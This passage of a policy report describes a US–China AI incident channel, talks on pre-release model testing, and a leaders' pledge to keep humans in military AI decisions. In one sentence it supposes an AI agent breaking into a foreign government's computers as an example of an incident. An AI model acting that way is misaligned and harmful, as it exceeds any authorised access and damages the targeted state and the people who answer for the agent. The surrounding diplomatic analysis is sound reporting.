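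ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two announcements. They are nearly identical, except that the White House calls AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it. Neither quoted passage defines an incident. An AI agent that broke into a foreign government's computers would presumably count, and the theft of a leading model might. A surprisingly high test score probably would not, unless the two governments agreed that either could use the channel to ask about one.

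Bessent described the dialogue's purpose in November as guarding against shared risks and preventing "a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange their best practices for testing advanced models before release. Even without the test results, a Chinese analyst who knew how American testers set up their harnesses would be less likely to mistake a change of harness for a leap in ability.

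Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that the details of the incident channel were to be settled in the coming days. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety, while Trump opposed any global regulation that might stifle the technology. The next day Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Scher and colleagues note that the two countries had reached a narrower understanding about nuclear weapons in 2024. Such promises concern how a government will use AI, and a rival would find them very hard to check.

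The two governments, or at least their leaders, have therefore talked since the September announcement, and they set the next formal round of the dialogue for 27 November. In the public accounts of these meetings, neither government claimed to have explained how any particular model was made. The channel grew out of trade talks led by economic officials, who are unlikely to know about a theft by an intelligence service. If an American official used the channel to ask about a sudden Chinese gain, her counterpart might sincerely tell her that Chinese engineers had done it by themselves.
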